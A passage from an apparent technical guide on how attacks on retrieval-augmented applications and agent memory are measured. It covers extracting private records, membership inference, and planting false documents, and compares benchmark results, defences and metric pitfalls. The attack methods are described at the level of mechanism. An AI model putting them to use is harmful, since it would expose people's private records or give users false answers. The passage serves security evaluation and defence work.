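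A semantic score of 55.9 percent measures average similarity in meaning, not the share of information that leaked. A general explanation of atrial fibrillation is fairly close in meaning to the record of a patient who has it, even if it contains nothing about the patient. Combined effectiveness is stricter because it counts a retrieved record only if the reply is similar enough to it to meet the threshold θ. In the same run, IKEA retrieved 312 different records, of which only about 55 met this condition. Average semantic similarity would therefore overstate how much this attack extracted, although a lexical measure alone would understate it.

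### Six attacks and four defences

Qi and colleagues presented their benchmark at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. Each attack sends 200 queries, and the application retrieves three records for each, so an attack can retrieve at most 600 different records. The four main datasets are HealthCareMagic (conversations between patients and doctors), Enron (company emails), questions and answers about Harry Potter, and descriptions of Pokémon.

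Three of the attacks are simple baselines that send random sentences, random word fragments, or text optimised to match a randomly chosen embedding. The other three, DGEA, CopyBreak and IKEA, adapt to what they have already extracted. The five attacks other than IKEA use the same instruction to copy the retrieved text, so differences between them come from how their queries steer retrieval.

These are the results on HealthCareMagic without a defence, in percent.

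| Attack | Retrieval effectiveness | Generation effectiveness (lexical) | Combined effectiveness (semantic) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 4.0 | 100 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Random word fragments | 14.7 | 99.6 | 14.7 | 100 |
| CopyBreak | 22.5 | 99.7 | 22.5 | 100 |
| Random embeddings | 41.0 | 99.1 | 41.0 | 100 |
| DGEA | 58.2 | 99.5 | 58.2 | 100 |
| IKEA | 46.0 | 11.2 | 8.8 | 100 |

Every attack has an ASR of 100 percent, so ASR cannot rank them. The attack with random sentences succeeded on all 200 queries but retrieved only 24 different records (4 percent of 600 slots). DGEA retrieved 349 and got the model to reproduce nearly all of them. IKEA ranked second at retrieval but second to last overall, and only measuring the stages separately explains the difference.

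DGEA's lead also depends on the attacker having the application's own embedding model, as the benchmark's tests with mismatched models showed.

The four defences act at different points. Query block uses a language model to judge whether a query is an attempt to extract data, and rejects it if so. Threshold discards retrieved records that are not similar enough to the query. System block adds an instruction not to reveal sensitive or raw content, and Summary adds one to summarise the relevant content instead of repeating it. The next table shows how the defences affected DGEA and IKEA on HealthCareMagic, in percent.

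| Defence | DGEA retrieval | DGEA generation (semantic) | DGEA combined | DGEA ASR | IKEA combined | IKEA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 99.9 | 58.2 | 100 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Query block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 100 |
| Threshold | 4.7 | 99.9 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 98.5 |
| System block | 58.3 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Summary | 64.0 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 43.5 |

On every dataset, Query block stopped all the attacks that demand copies but had no effect on IKEA. Threshold worked against DGEA because DGEA's optimised queries are not natural language and do not closely resemble any real record. But the generation score stayed at 99.9 percent because the model still copied the few records that passed the threshold, so the defence would appear to have failed if judged by that score alone.

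For IKEA, the choice of metric changes which defence looks best. Summary was the only defence that lowered ASR much, but it barely changed combined effectiveness. System block cut combined effectiveness by about two thirds and left ASR at 100 percent. System block is an instruction to rely on general knowledge, and a reply that does so still counts toward ASR. On Enron, however, Summary had slightly lower combined effectiveness than System block.

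Using a similarity threshold as a defence also affects legitimate queries. Their recall began to fall at a threshold of 0.3 and fell substantially at 0.5. Qi and colleagues suggest 0.3 as a compromise, or 0.5 for operators who accept losing some useful results.

The attacks also differ in what they cost the attacker, although all of them use 200 target calls. IKEA and CopyBreak call a language model repeatedly to revise their queries and use the most tokens. DGEA and the random-embedding attack need no language model, but they spend time searching for the best word fragments. That time grows with the number of optimisation rounds, the length of the query and the number of candidate replacements. DGEA is the slower of the two because it first looks for a target far from everything it has extracted. (The benchmark's cost analysis assigns the random-sentence attack's model calls to the random-fragment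 attack, so those two labels seem to have been swapped.)

### A score that rises under a defence

Averaged over the benchmark's four datasets, IKEA's retrieval effectiveness rises from 24.5 percent without a defence to 31.3 percent with Threshold. This is surprising because Threshold only removes records.

EE_R can rise even when fewer different records reach the model. Suppose the clinic adds a threshold that empties 500 of the 800 slots, mostly repeats, and leaves 200 different records in the other 300. EE_R rises from 37.5 to 66.7 percent, although the model receives 100 fewer different records. IKEA's score could have risen for the same reason if the benchmark divided by the number of records left after filtering.

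The published figures suggest a different explanation, though this is an inference. With Threshold on the Pokémon data, DGEA has an ASR of 0.5 percent, meaning one query in 200 succeeded, and a generation score of 100 percent. So only one query seems to have retrieved anything. It retrieved at most three records, all different, so EE_R would be 100 percent if the filter had shrunk the denominator. The reported value is 0.5 percent, which is 3 / 600. Every other retrieval score under Threshold also equals a whole number of records divided by 600, after rounding. The denominator therefore appears to have stayed at 600 regardless of how many records the filter removed.

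IKEA's average retrieval effectiveness of 24.5 percent without a defence is probably the unusual number. The average is between 33 and 34 percent under the three defences that don't filter retrieved records, and slightly lower, at 31.3 percent, under Threshold. Without a defence, IKEA scored 46.0 percent on HealthCareMagic and 20.8 percent on Enron, so its scores on the other two datasets would have to add up to about 31 for the average to be 24.5. Under each of the four defences, those two scores add up to between 60 and 66. Either one undefended run went unusually badly or the average contains an error.

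Qi and colleagues modified each attack so that new queries also had to differ from earlier ones, and retrieval effectiveness rose for all six attacks. IKEA's rise, from 24.5 to 35.5 percent, is among the largest, but it would be about two points if measured from a baseline of 33 or 34 percent.

### The same quantities under other names

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six extraction attacks against 14 language models and always used k × N as the score's denominator, where k is the number of records per query and N is the number of queries. This is the most records an attack could obtain. Because it is fixed in advance, a filter can't raise the score by leaving some of the k slots empty.

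Papers on extraction use different names for largely the same quantities, and "EE" has two definitions. The table also includes two studies of agent memory, described below.

| What it measures | Qi and colleagues | LeakDojo | *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* | *Isolated but Exposed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct records retrieved, per slot | Retrieval effectiveness (EE_R) | Adversarial retrieval coverage | Retrieved number (a count, not divided) | – |
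| Distinct records leaked, per slot | Combined effectiveness (EE) | Chunk cumulative leakage | Extracted efficiency (EE) | – |
| Distinct records leaked, as a share of the store | – | – | – | Record extraction rate |
| Share of queries that succeed | ASR | Successful leak trigger | Any extracted rate | – |

The word "coverage" in LeakDojo's second metric is a trap, because it refers to slots and not to the store.

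Even measures in the same row may use different success rules. In LeakDojo, a query succeeds if the reply reproduces at least one retrieved text with a ROUGE-L recall above 0.5. On the Enron emails, IKEA succeeded on 48 percent of queries with Gemini-3-flash and 27 percent with GPT-5.1. The KDD benchmark requires only an informative reply and a retrieved record, and IKEA's ASR on Enron was 93 percent there, even with Query block in place. The benchmarks used different models, but LeakDojo's requirement for similar wording probably accounts for much of the gap, because IKEA mostly elicits paraphrases.

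LeakDojo's results are good evidence for measuring retrieval and copying separately. One attack with a fixed list of queries retrieved a similar share of distinct Enron texts whichever model the application used, at 87.4 percent with Gemini-3-flash, 87.0 with GPT-5.1 and 83.3 with o4-mini. The share of queries that triggered a leak was 88.5, 84.5 and 31.7 percent, respectively. Total leakage was therefore 72.3 percent with Gemini-3-flash and 20.7 percent with o4-mini, almost entirely because o4-mini copied the retrieved text less often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leakage is roughly the product of how widely the queries retrieve and how reliably the instruction makes the model copy. They also found more leakage from models that follow instructions better. The KDD benchmark found the same contrast when it compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with two smaller open models.

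DGEA's results differ sharply between the two benchmarks. It has the highest average retrieval effectiveness in the KDD benchmark, including 90.5 percent on Enron. In LeakDojo, its figure on Enron is 15.2 percent with Gemini-3-flash and 17.1 percent with GPT-5.1, the lowest of the six attacks with both models. A mismatch between the attacker's embedding model and the application's could explain the gap, since DGEA does badly in the KDD benchmark when the two differ. But the cause isn't certain, because LeakDojo's applications also chose retrieved texts partly for their diversity, and some rewrote the queries or reordered the results.

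### Extraction from an agent's memory

When an agent saves past conversations, each record may contain something a user typed in confidence. MEXTRA, the attack in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, targets these stored user queries. Using 30 prompts on each agent, it extracted 50 of 200 stored queries from EHRAgent, a health-records agent, and 26 of 200 from RAP, an online-shopping agent.

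The paper calls these counts the extracted number. Extracted efficiency is the count divided by n × k, where n is the number of prompts and k is the number of records retrieved per prompt. EHRAgent retrieves four records per prompt, so its efficiency is 50 / 120, or 0.42. RAP retrieves three, so its efficiency is 26 / 90, or 0.29. Coverage is lower, at 25 percent for EHRAgent and 13 percent for RAP.

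The complete extraction rate is the share of prompts that extract all k retrieved queries, and the any extraction rate is the share that extract at least one. Both are 0.83 for EHRAgent, so 25 of the 30 prompts returned everything the agent had retrieved and the other five returned nothing. Those 25 prompts returned 100 stored queries, but only 50 were distinct. For RAP, the rates are 0.87 and 0.90, and about two thirds of the extracted queries were repeats. Both agents returned nearly everything they retrieved, so the attack was limited by different prompts retrieving the same records.

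The any extraction rate can be high even when little has leaked. A weaker version of the attack, without instructions on how to format the output, extracted at least one stored query from RAP with 70 percent of its prompts. Only 17 percent of the prompts extracted the full set of retrieved queries, and all the prompts together extracted six different queries.

A count of extracted records doesn't account for the size of the memory. Enlarging EHRAgent's memory from 50 records to 500 raised the number of extracted records from 31 to 59 and efficiency from 0.26 to 0.49. The paper concludes that a larger memory carries a higher risk, but coverage, the share of stored records extracted, fell from 62 to 12 percent. The count is the relevant measure for an operator concerned about the total loss. For someone whose record is in the memory, the chance of exposure fell by about four fifths, if all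 records are equally exposed.

How the agent searches its memory also made a large difference. EHRAgent compares queries by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. When the experimenters switched it to embeddings from a small language model, the same attack extracted 20 of the 200 stored queries instead of 50. An extraction score depends on the attack and the memory design, so a report needs to give both.

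*Isolated but Exposed*, from July 2026, reports a record extraction rate, which is the same as coverage. The attacker controls a tool that the agent calls, such as a weather service, and the agent sends private records to that tool. With GPT-5-mini and 200 records in memory, the attack recovered 80.0 percent of the records when users triggered the malicious tool 200 times. In a separate setting, where the attack leaves instructions in memory to restart itself, it recovered 47.0 percent with 20 triggers.

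Triggers and queries are different units because a single trigger can start several rounds of retrieval, five in the basic setting, with three records per round. If each of the 200 triggers led to five full rounds, there would be 3,000 slots for retrieved records, and 160 distinct records would mean an efficiency of about 5 percent. That is far below the 42 percent of MEXTRA's attack on EHRAgent, although coverage is more than three times as high. The low efficiency hardly matters when the attacker has unlimited opportunities, but it would if the operator limited the number of tool calls.

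The same study re-ran MEXTRA and obtained a record extraction rate of 3.0 percent, compared with 25 percent in the attack's original test on EHRAgent. The results don't contradict each other, because the re-run had to deliver MEXTRA through the malicious tool, to a different agent with different records. A coverage figure therefore means little without a description of the attacker's access.

*Isolated but Exposed* also reports the semantic similarity between the extracted content and the stored record. Similarity was 1.00 with an ordinary memory and 0.82 with a memory system that summarises what it stores. The record extraction rate for the summarising system was 55.0 percent. Evaluators who require exact copies could miss much of that leakage, and those who accept loose matches should report how similar a match must be.

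### Was this record in the store?

Some attackers already have a candidate record, or at least a name, and use membership inference to find out whether it is in the store. If the store belongs to a clinic that treats a single stigmatised disease, learning that a person's file is in it reveals the diagnosis, even if no text leaks.

A membership inference attack usually gives each candidate a score, and the attacker treats candidates above a cut-off as members. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the real members (a higher true positive rate, or TPR), but it also flags more candidates who aren't in the store (a higher false positive rate, or FPR). The area under the curve (AUC) that plots TPR against FPR summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. Random guessing has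 an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

Because the AUC is an average, it can be low for the attacks that matter most for privacy. For example, attack A recognises 10 percent of the clinic's patients with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely better than chance. Attack B gives non-patients scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and patients scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Its AUC is 0.75, but it can't identify anyone with confidence because many non-patients also have high scores.

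Evaluators can show the difference by reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1 percent. At that FPR, A has a TPR of about 10 percent and B has a TPR of 0.2 percent. If the attacker tests all 100,000 residents of a town, 1,000 of whom are patients, both attacks wrongly flag 99 people, but A also flags about 101 real patients while B flags two. With a stricter cut-off, A would flag 100 patients and nobody else.

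Measuring such a low FPR requires many non-members. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1 percent is one false positive, and a second would double the rate. The non-members also have to resemble the members. If all the records in the store are from this year and all the comparison records are from 2015, an attack can score well by recognising dates. And if the language model was trained on the records, it may respond to them differently even when the application retrieves nothing.

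A high AUC doesn't imply high coverage, because an attack may reliably identify which records are stored without extracting any of their text. An attack that copies many records may also be unable to tell whether a particular person's file is among the stored records it missed.

### Do any metrics account for sensitivity?

All the extraction metrics above give a record of an appointment time the same weight as a record of an HIV test. *RAG Security and Privacy* defines leakage over a subset of the store that holds the sensitive content, and the target set D* in the formulas of Qi and colleagues can be restricted in the same way. Evaluators can then leave out harmless records, but the metrics still don't distinguish between more and less sensitive records within the set.

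In an experiment on storage formats, Qi and colleagues measure leaked content more directly. They count key pieces of private information instead of records, still giving each piece the same weight, and divide by the number of tokens retrieved. By this measure, a store of short factual triplets (two entities and the relation between them) leaked more per token than a store of whole records, and fixed-length chunks leaked least.

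None of these studies weights records by sensitivity, although the calculation would be easy. Weighted coverage would be the total weight of the recovered records divided by the total weight of all records in the store. Suppose 50 of the clinic's records contain HIV results and have a weight of 10 each, while the other 950 have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 1,450. One attacker recovers 120 ordinary records, and another recovers 80 ordinary records and 40 with HIV results. Both have a coverage of 12 percent, but their weighted coverage is 8 percent and 33 percent, respectively.

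The weights are a value judgment, and someone could choose them after seeing the results to favour either attack. Reporting coverage separately for each category avoids this problem and shows that the first attacker has none of the HIV records while the second has 80 percent.

Neither approach helps if the success rule misses the leak. Under LeakDojo's rule, a reply that reveals only a patient's name and HIV status from a 200-word record would count as a failed attack, because it reproduces far less than half of the text.

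## How is the effect of planted documents on answers measured?

Suppose someone plants a leaflet with a false dose in the clinic's document store. Like any planted text, it works only if the application retrieves it and the model bases its answer on it rather than on the other retrieved texts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known attack of this kind, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

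### Retrieved, then believed

The two conditions correspond to two rates. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, multiply them to get the attack success rate:

end-to-end success rate = retrieval success rate × conditional success rate.

A leaflet with a retrieval success rate of 50 percent and a conditional success rate of 80 percent has an end-to-end rate of 40 percent. A second leaflet that the application retrieves every time, but that convinces the model only 40 percent of the time, scores the same. The first could become twice as effective if the attacker made it easier to find. The second has nothing left to gain from better retrieval. (For records planted through an agent's own memory, the write to memory adds a third factor.)

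The product is exact only if the attacker's answer never appears without the planted text. Write R for the retrieval success rate, C for the conditional success rate and B for the rate at which the attacker's answer appears when the application retrieves no planted text. Then

ASR = R × C + (1 − R) × B.

Evaluators can keep B close to zero by dropping questions to which the application already gives the attacker's answer.

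R also has to be a share of questions. Song and colleagues define it as the share of planted documents that reach the top k. The two shares are equal when there is one planted document per question, but they may differ when there are five. If the application retrieves three of the five for every question, 60 percent of the documents reach the top k, but 100 percent of the questions are exposed to at least one. If it retrieves all five for 60 questions in 100 and none for the rest, both figures are 60 percent.

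### Precision, recall and F1

Many papers describe retrieval with three other numbers. Suppose the attacker plants m texts for a question, the application retrieves k texts, and x of those k are planted. Then

- precision = x / k, the share of the retrieved texts that are planted
- recall = x / m, the share of the planted texts that the application retrieves
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2x / (k + m).

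Papers average these over all questions. High values are good for the attacker.

The simplified formula shows that F1 has a ceiling that depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker plants one text, x is at most 1, so F1 can't exceed 2 / (k + 1). With five retrieved texts the ceiling is 0.33, even if the application retrieves the planted text every time. An attack with one text and an F1 of 0.33 therefore has perfect retrieval, while an attack with five texts and the same F1 gets fewer than two of them retrieved on average. (The letter N is a trap here. It means the number of planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* and the number of retrieved texts in the paper on CorruptRAG, discussed below.)

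A simpler measure is the retrieval failure rate, the share of questions for which the application retrieves none of the planted texts, or 1 − R. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, planted six texts per question and retrieved ten. One retriever returned an average of 4 planted texts per question and had a failure rate of zero. Another returned an average of 3.75 and had a failure rate of 8.1 percent. Their F1 scores, by the formula above, are 0.50 and 0.47, so F1 barely reflects the difference in failure rates.

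### The set-up inherited from PoisonedRAG

Much later work reuses the test conditions of *PoisonedRAG*. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several texts) and MS-MARCO (real Bing searches). GPT-4 made up a wrong target answer for each question. The attacker planted five texts per question, the application retrieved five, and an attack counted as successful if the answer met the substring rule.

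With PaLM 2 and no access to the retriever's internals, the attack succeeded on 97 percent of questions from Natural Questions, 99 percent from HotpotQA, and 91 percent from MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues checked the substring rule by hand on Natural Questions. Its success rates were usually within five percentage points of those based on human judgment, but for one model the rule gave 96 percent and human judgment gave 88 percent.

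Their comparison with other attacks on Natural Questions is the clearest illustration of what a single stage can hide.

| Planted text | F1 of retrieval | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 1.0 | 3 |
| Random characters optimised for retrieval | 0.99 | 1 |
| Text optimised to produce the answer (GCG) | 0.0 | 2 |
| False information without retrieval optimisation | 0.48 | 69 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.96 | 97 |

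The first attack has the highest F1 of the five, although it almost never works. The first three attacks have nearly the same ASR, but the first two fail at generation and the third fails at retrieval. The GCG texts were hardly ever retrieved, so their 2 percent probably estimates B.

F1 isn't a substitute for R either. The false-information attack had an F1 of 0.48 and an ASR of 69 percent, so the application must have retrieved at least one planted text for well over half of the questions, and one was often enough for the attack to succeed.

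### The number of planted texts is a budget

When the attacker plants five texts and the application retrieves five, the planted texts can fill the whole context. An F1 of 0.96 means they took up 4.8 of the five places on average. The 97 percent success rate therefore mostly measures how a model answers when nearly all the retrieved texts support the same false answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that real attackers will rarely manage to plant several texts per question. They ran 50 Natural Questions queries through a clean application and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of the top five texts were relevant. Most queries had fewer than three relevant texts, so five planted texts will outnumber the correct ones almost regardless of their quality. Planting more texts also takes more resources and makes detection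 more likely. Their attack, CorruptRAG, is limited to one planted text per question, which has to compete with up to four genuine ones. The AS version fills in a fixed template, and the AK version has a language model rewrite the filled-in template to look like ordinary knowledge.

A paper that reports an ASR for planted texts should also report how many texts were planted, just as it should report the number of attempts for a jailbreak. Ideally, it would give the rate for one planted text, then two, and so on up to k. The share of the store that is poisoned is much less useful. Five texts are a tiny share of the 2,681,468 in the Natural Questions store, but they could be all the model receives if the application retrieves five texts per question.

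### RAG Security Bench

RAG Security Bench, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, is the most extensive comparison of attacks that plant documents. Seven of its 13 attacks aim at false answers, three at refusals and three at triggered refusals. The benchmark uses 100 questions per category of attack, retrieves five texts for each question, and averages the results of five runs. GPT-4o-mini answers the questions and also judges the answers.

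Its 15 datasets are five ordinary ones (the three from *PoisonedRAG*, plus SQuAD and BoolQ) and two expanded versions of each. The expanded versions add either 5 or 30 texts per target question, all of which support the correct answer. The table gives results on Natural Questions for ten of the attacks, with ASR in percent.

| Attack | Goal | ASR, original store | ASR, 5 texts added | ASR, 30 texts added | F1, original | F1, 5 added |
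|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | 62 | 11 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | False answer | 64 | 15 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Prompt injection, white-box | False answer | 97 | 14 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| AGGD | False answer | 51 | 4 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | False answer | 89 | 14 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 88 | 50 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
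| JamOracle | Refusal | 87 | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| AgentPoison | Triggered refusal | 99 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| BadRAG | Triggered refusal | 35 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Phantom | Triggered refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two versions of CorruptRAG are one point apart on the original store, but 36 points apart when the store holds five correct texts per question. In the second case, CorruptRAG-AK is also far ahead of every other attack in the table. The difference doesn't appear on the original store because most questions there have only one correct text among the top five, which leaves plenty of room for planted ones.

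The extra texts reduce attack success by pushing planted texts out of the top five and by giving the model correct evidence against those that remain. For black-box PoisonedRAG, the number of planted texts among the five fell from 4.8 to 2.4. CorruptRAG-AK had slightly fewer left, 2.0, but succeeded on 50 percent of questions, compared with 11 percent for PoisonedRAG. Its advantage therefore comes from how strongly its retrieved texts influence the model's answer.

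These conversions from F1 to numbers of texts assume five planted texts per question, which we can infer from the scores. CorruptRAG-AK had an F1 of 1.00 on HotpotQA, and with five retrieved texts, F1 can reach 1 only if five texts are planted. The highest possible F1 is 0.33 for one planted text, 0.89 for four and 0.91 for six. So the benchmark's 88 and 50 percent are apparently rates for five CorruptRAG texts, and they don't measure how well the attack does with the single text it was designed for.

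#### What a thin store measures

The 62 and 11 percent figures are better read as results for two kinds of topic. A drug that only one leaflet in the clinic's store mentions resembles the original dataset (62 percent), and a drug that thirty documents describe is closer to the expanded one (11 percent). The drop doesn't make 11 percent the true figure, because the experimenters helped the application retrieve the extra texts, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, by putting the target question at the start of each one, as black-box PoisonedRAG does with its own texts. An operator couldn't do this for questions that an attacker hasn't yet chosen. Evaluators can make their results easier to apply by stating how many correct texts a clean application retrieves for each target question, and by reporting ASR separately for well-covered and poorly covered questions.

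Retrieving more texts doesn't have the same effect as adding correct ones. On the original Natural Questions store, most attacks worked about equally well however many texts the application retrieved, since the additional texts were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded stores, retrieving more texts raised the recall of planted texts but didn't raise ASR for most attacks, so reporting only recall would make it look as if the danger had grown.

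PoisonedRAG's result on the original store is 35 points below the 97 percent that Zou and colleagues reported. F1 is 0.96 in both studies, so the loss is at the generation stage. PaLM 2 was no longer available, and the benchmark also used GPT-4o-mini to write the planted texts, which it often failed to do even after the maximum number of tries. Having GPT-4.1 write them raised ASR by about 20 points. Cost was one reason for using the weaker model. Zhang, Xin and colleagues estimate that running this one attack on this one dataset costs $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. The benchmark probably understates what a better-funded attacker could do.

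#### Seven defences

The benchmark tests each attack against seven defences. Paraphrasing rewords the query. InstructRAG, RobustRAG and AstuteRAG change how the application uses retrieved texts. PPL and Norm try to detect and remove planted texts. TrustRAG combines detection and removal with changes to how the application uses retrieved texts. These are the results for three attacks on Natural Questions, in percent.

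| Defence | PoisonedRAG (black-box): ASR / accuracy | CorruptRAG-AK: ASR / accuracy | JamOracle: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 27 | 88 / 4 | 87 / 13 |
| Paraphrasing | 62 / 25 | 83 / 4 | 97 / 2 |
| InstructRAG | 57 / 39 | 62 / 37 | 0 / 78 |
| RobustRAG | 31 / 43 | 26 / 46 | 11 / 78 |
| AstuteRAG | 58 / 39 | 69 / 23 | 1 / 73 |
| PPL | 60 / 27 | 89 / 4 | 88 / 12 |
| Norm | 61 / 27 | 89 / 4 | 87 / 12 |
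| TrustRAG | 5 / 68 | 4 / 70 | 1 / 74 |

InstructRAG completely stops JamOracle as measured by ASR, but the application still answers only 78 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 99 percent with a clean store and no defence. TrustRAG reduces ASR to 5 percent or less in all three columns, but accuracy remains 12 to 25 points below the clean level. Part of the lost accuracy may come from the defences themselves. Running each defence on a clean store would separate its effect from that of the attack.

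### Answers that are neither right nor the attacker's

Accuracy and ASR often add up to much less than 100 percent. On MS-MARCO with five correct texts added, black-box PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 30 percent, while accuracy fell from 97 percent to 34. At least 36 percent of the answers were therefore neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. ASR alone would account for less than half of the drop in accuracy.

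An attack that aims to make the application refuse counts as successful whenever the reply amounts to "I don't know". Applications also give that reply when they find nothing useful, so B may be large, which can make the ASR misleading. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that merely adding trigger phrases to questions frequently produced refusals, and they had to choose a separate set of questions for each category of attack. Phantom's ASR on Natural Questions was 0 without a defence and 30 percent with paraphrasing. The application had retrieved none of Phantom's texts without the defence, so the refusals more likely came from rewording the questions than from the attack, though only a run on a clean store could confirm this.

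#### Soft failures

An attacker can also make answers useless without causing a refusal. When asked about a dose, the clinic's assistant might write fluently about conflicting sources and individual circumstances but never give a number. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this a soft failure in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. They measure it with an Answer Utility Score from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 mini assigns the score based on whether the reply solves the problem, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is real information.

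They derive three metrics from this score.

- The soft-failure attack success rate (SASR) is the share of replies that score from 2.0 to 3.5.
- The hard-failure attack success rate (HASR) is the share that score below 2.0, which are refusals or statements that the information is insufficient.
- Target deviation is the average distance between a reply's score and 3.0, the score the attacker is aiming for.

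The experimenters counted only questions that the clean application answered with a score of at least 4.0, so most of the damage should be due to the attack. They also raised k from 5 to 6 during the attacks, so the one planted document didn't displace any of the original texts and a bad answer couldn't result from missing evidence. This isolates the document's effect on the model, but the tested application retrieves one more text than it normally would.

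The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, in percent. The paper introduces DEJA, and the experimenters adapted the other three attacks to the same goal.

| Attack | Natural Questions: SASR | Natural Questions: HASR | HotpotQA: SASR | HotpotQA: HASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEJA | 92.3 | 1.0 | 79.9 | 13.7 |
| PoisonedRAG | 64.7 | 5.8 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Prompt injection | 41.6 | 30.4 | 16.2 | 78.6 |
| Jamming | 39.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 38.0 |

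Attacks score higher on SASR when the failures they cause are harder to notice. On HotpotQA, DEJA's SASR is five times as high as prompt injection's, but when soft and hard failures are added together, prompt injection ruined 95 percent of the answers and DEJA 94 percent. The combined rate is the better measure of lost service, and SASR is the better measure of how much of that loss would go unnoticed. Target deviation measures neither, because replies that score 2.0 and 4.0 are both 1.0 away from the target, even though the first is much less useful.

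Safety classifiers don't help detect soft failures. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues applied classifiers from JailbreakBench to DEJA's replies, and both the jailbreak rate and the refusal rate were effectively zero. This is expected, since a vague answer about a drug is neither harmful compliance nor a refusal.

The comparison between attacks has two weaknesses. First, as with *InceptionRAG*, DEJA's success is measured with the same score that guides its search, although Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that human checks and other judges support their results. Second, judging by the published rates, jamming may have been tested on more questions than three of the other attacks. On Natural Questions, the clean application gave good answers to 69 of the 100 questions. The rates for those three attacks fit three runs on 69 questions, while the rates for jamming fit three runs on 100. If jamming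 was tested on the full set, some of its hard failures happened on questions that the application couldn't answer anyway.

### Four outcomes

Lee and Kim sort answers into four categories: *gold* is the correct answer, *hijack* is the attacker's answer, *abstention* is when the application declines to answer, and *drift* is any other answer. ASR counts only hijacks. In the clinic, if the correct dose is 5 mg and the planted leaflet gives 50 mg, an answer of 20 mg is drift. This may be as dangerous for the doctor as a hijack, whereas an abstention only sends her to another source.

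Polymorphic sybil poisoning plants six differently worded texts that all support the same false answer. In the benchmark for this attack, five models answered 2,982 questions under three conditions: a clean store, an attack with ordinary retrieval, and Forced Exposure. Under Forced Exposure, the experimenters fill the ten retrieval slots themselves with six planted texts, two that support the correct answer, and two others. The retrieval success rate is then 1 by construction, so the hijack rate is the attack's success rate given retrieval. The table shows results for two of the models, in percent.

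| Model and condition | Gold | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, clean | 46.7 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, attack | 34.9 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Forced Exposure | 18.9 | 21.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clean | 44.9 | 0.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, attack | 32.8 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Forced Exposure | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 41.0 |

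Lee and Kim emphasise that abstention and drift, which ASR and accuracy don't distinguish, together make up 47 to 66 percent of answers under attack. Their combined share was higher with a clean store for every model, at 52 to 71 percent, so it shouldn't be read as damage from the attack. The baseline is high partly because the evaluator requires an exact match with a listed answer. A more lenient rule raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 points.

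A better measure of the damage tracks each question across both conditions. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly with a clean store, 30.4 percent stayed correct under Forced Exposure, 26.2 percent became hijacks, 31.4 percent became abstentions and 12.0 percent drifted. The model therefore lost 69.6 percent of its correct answers, and ASR would count well under half of those losses. Across the five models with the same retriever, abstentions and drift made up 62 to 73 percent of the lost answers.

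Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same hijack rate under Forced Exposure, but Qwen abstains far more often and GPT-OSS drifts more. Part of this difference, which Lee and Kim present as one that ASR can't detect, is an artefact of how replies were classified. GPT-OSS reached its output limit on 14 to 23 percent of these questions, and the evaluator counted the truncated replies as drift. Without them, its drift rate would be roughly 18 to 27 percent, close to Qwen's 23.8 percent. A fifth category for unusable output would have kept the truncated replies out of the drift rate.

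A test of how the wording of planted texts matters makes a stronger case for the four categories. Lee and Kim compared six near-identical copies of a planted text with six differently worded versions on 500 questions, again using Forced Exposure and Qwen2.5-72B. The copies had a hijack rate of 4.0 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the reworded texts. But the model answered only 16.4 percent of questions correctly when it saw the copies, slightly less than the 19.2 percent with the reworded texts, so ASR understates the harm the copies do. They mostly produced abstentions (38.2 percent) and drift (41.4 percent).

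## How is the hijacking of an agent's memory and actions measured?

An agent that saves notes and uses tools can do more damage than one that only answers questions. A note that the clinic's assistant saves today could make it send a patient's file to a stranger next month. Four things have to happen first:

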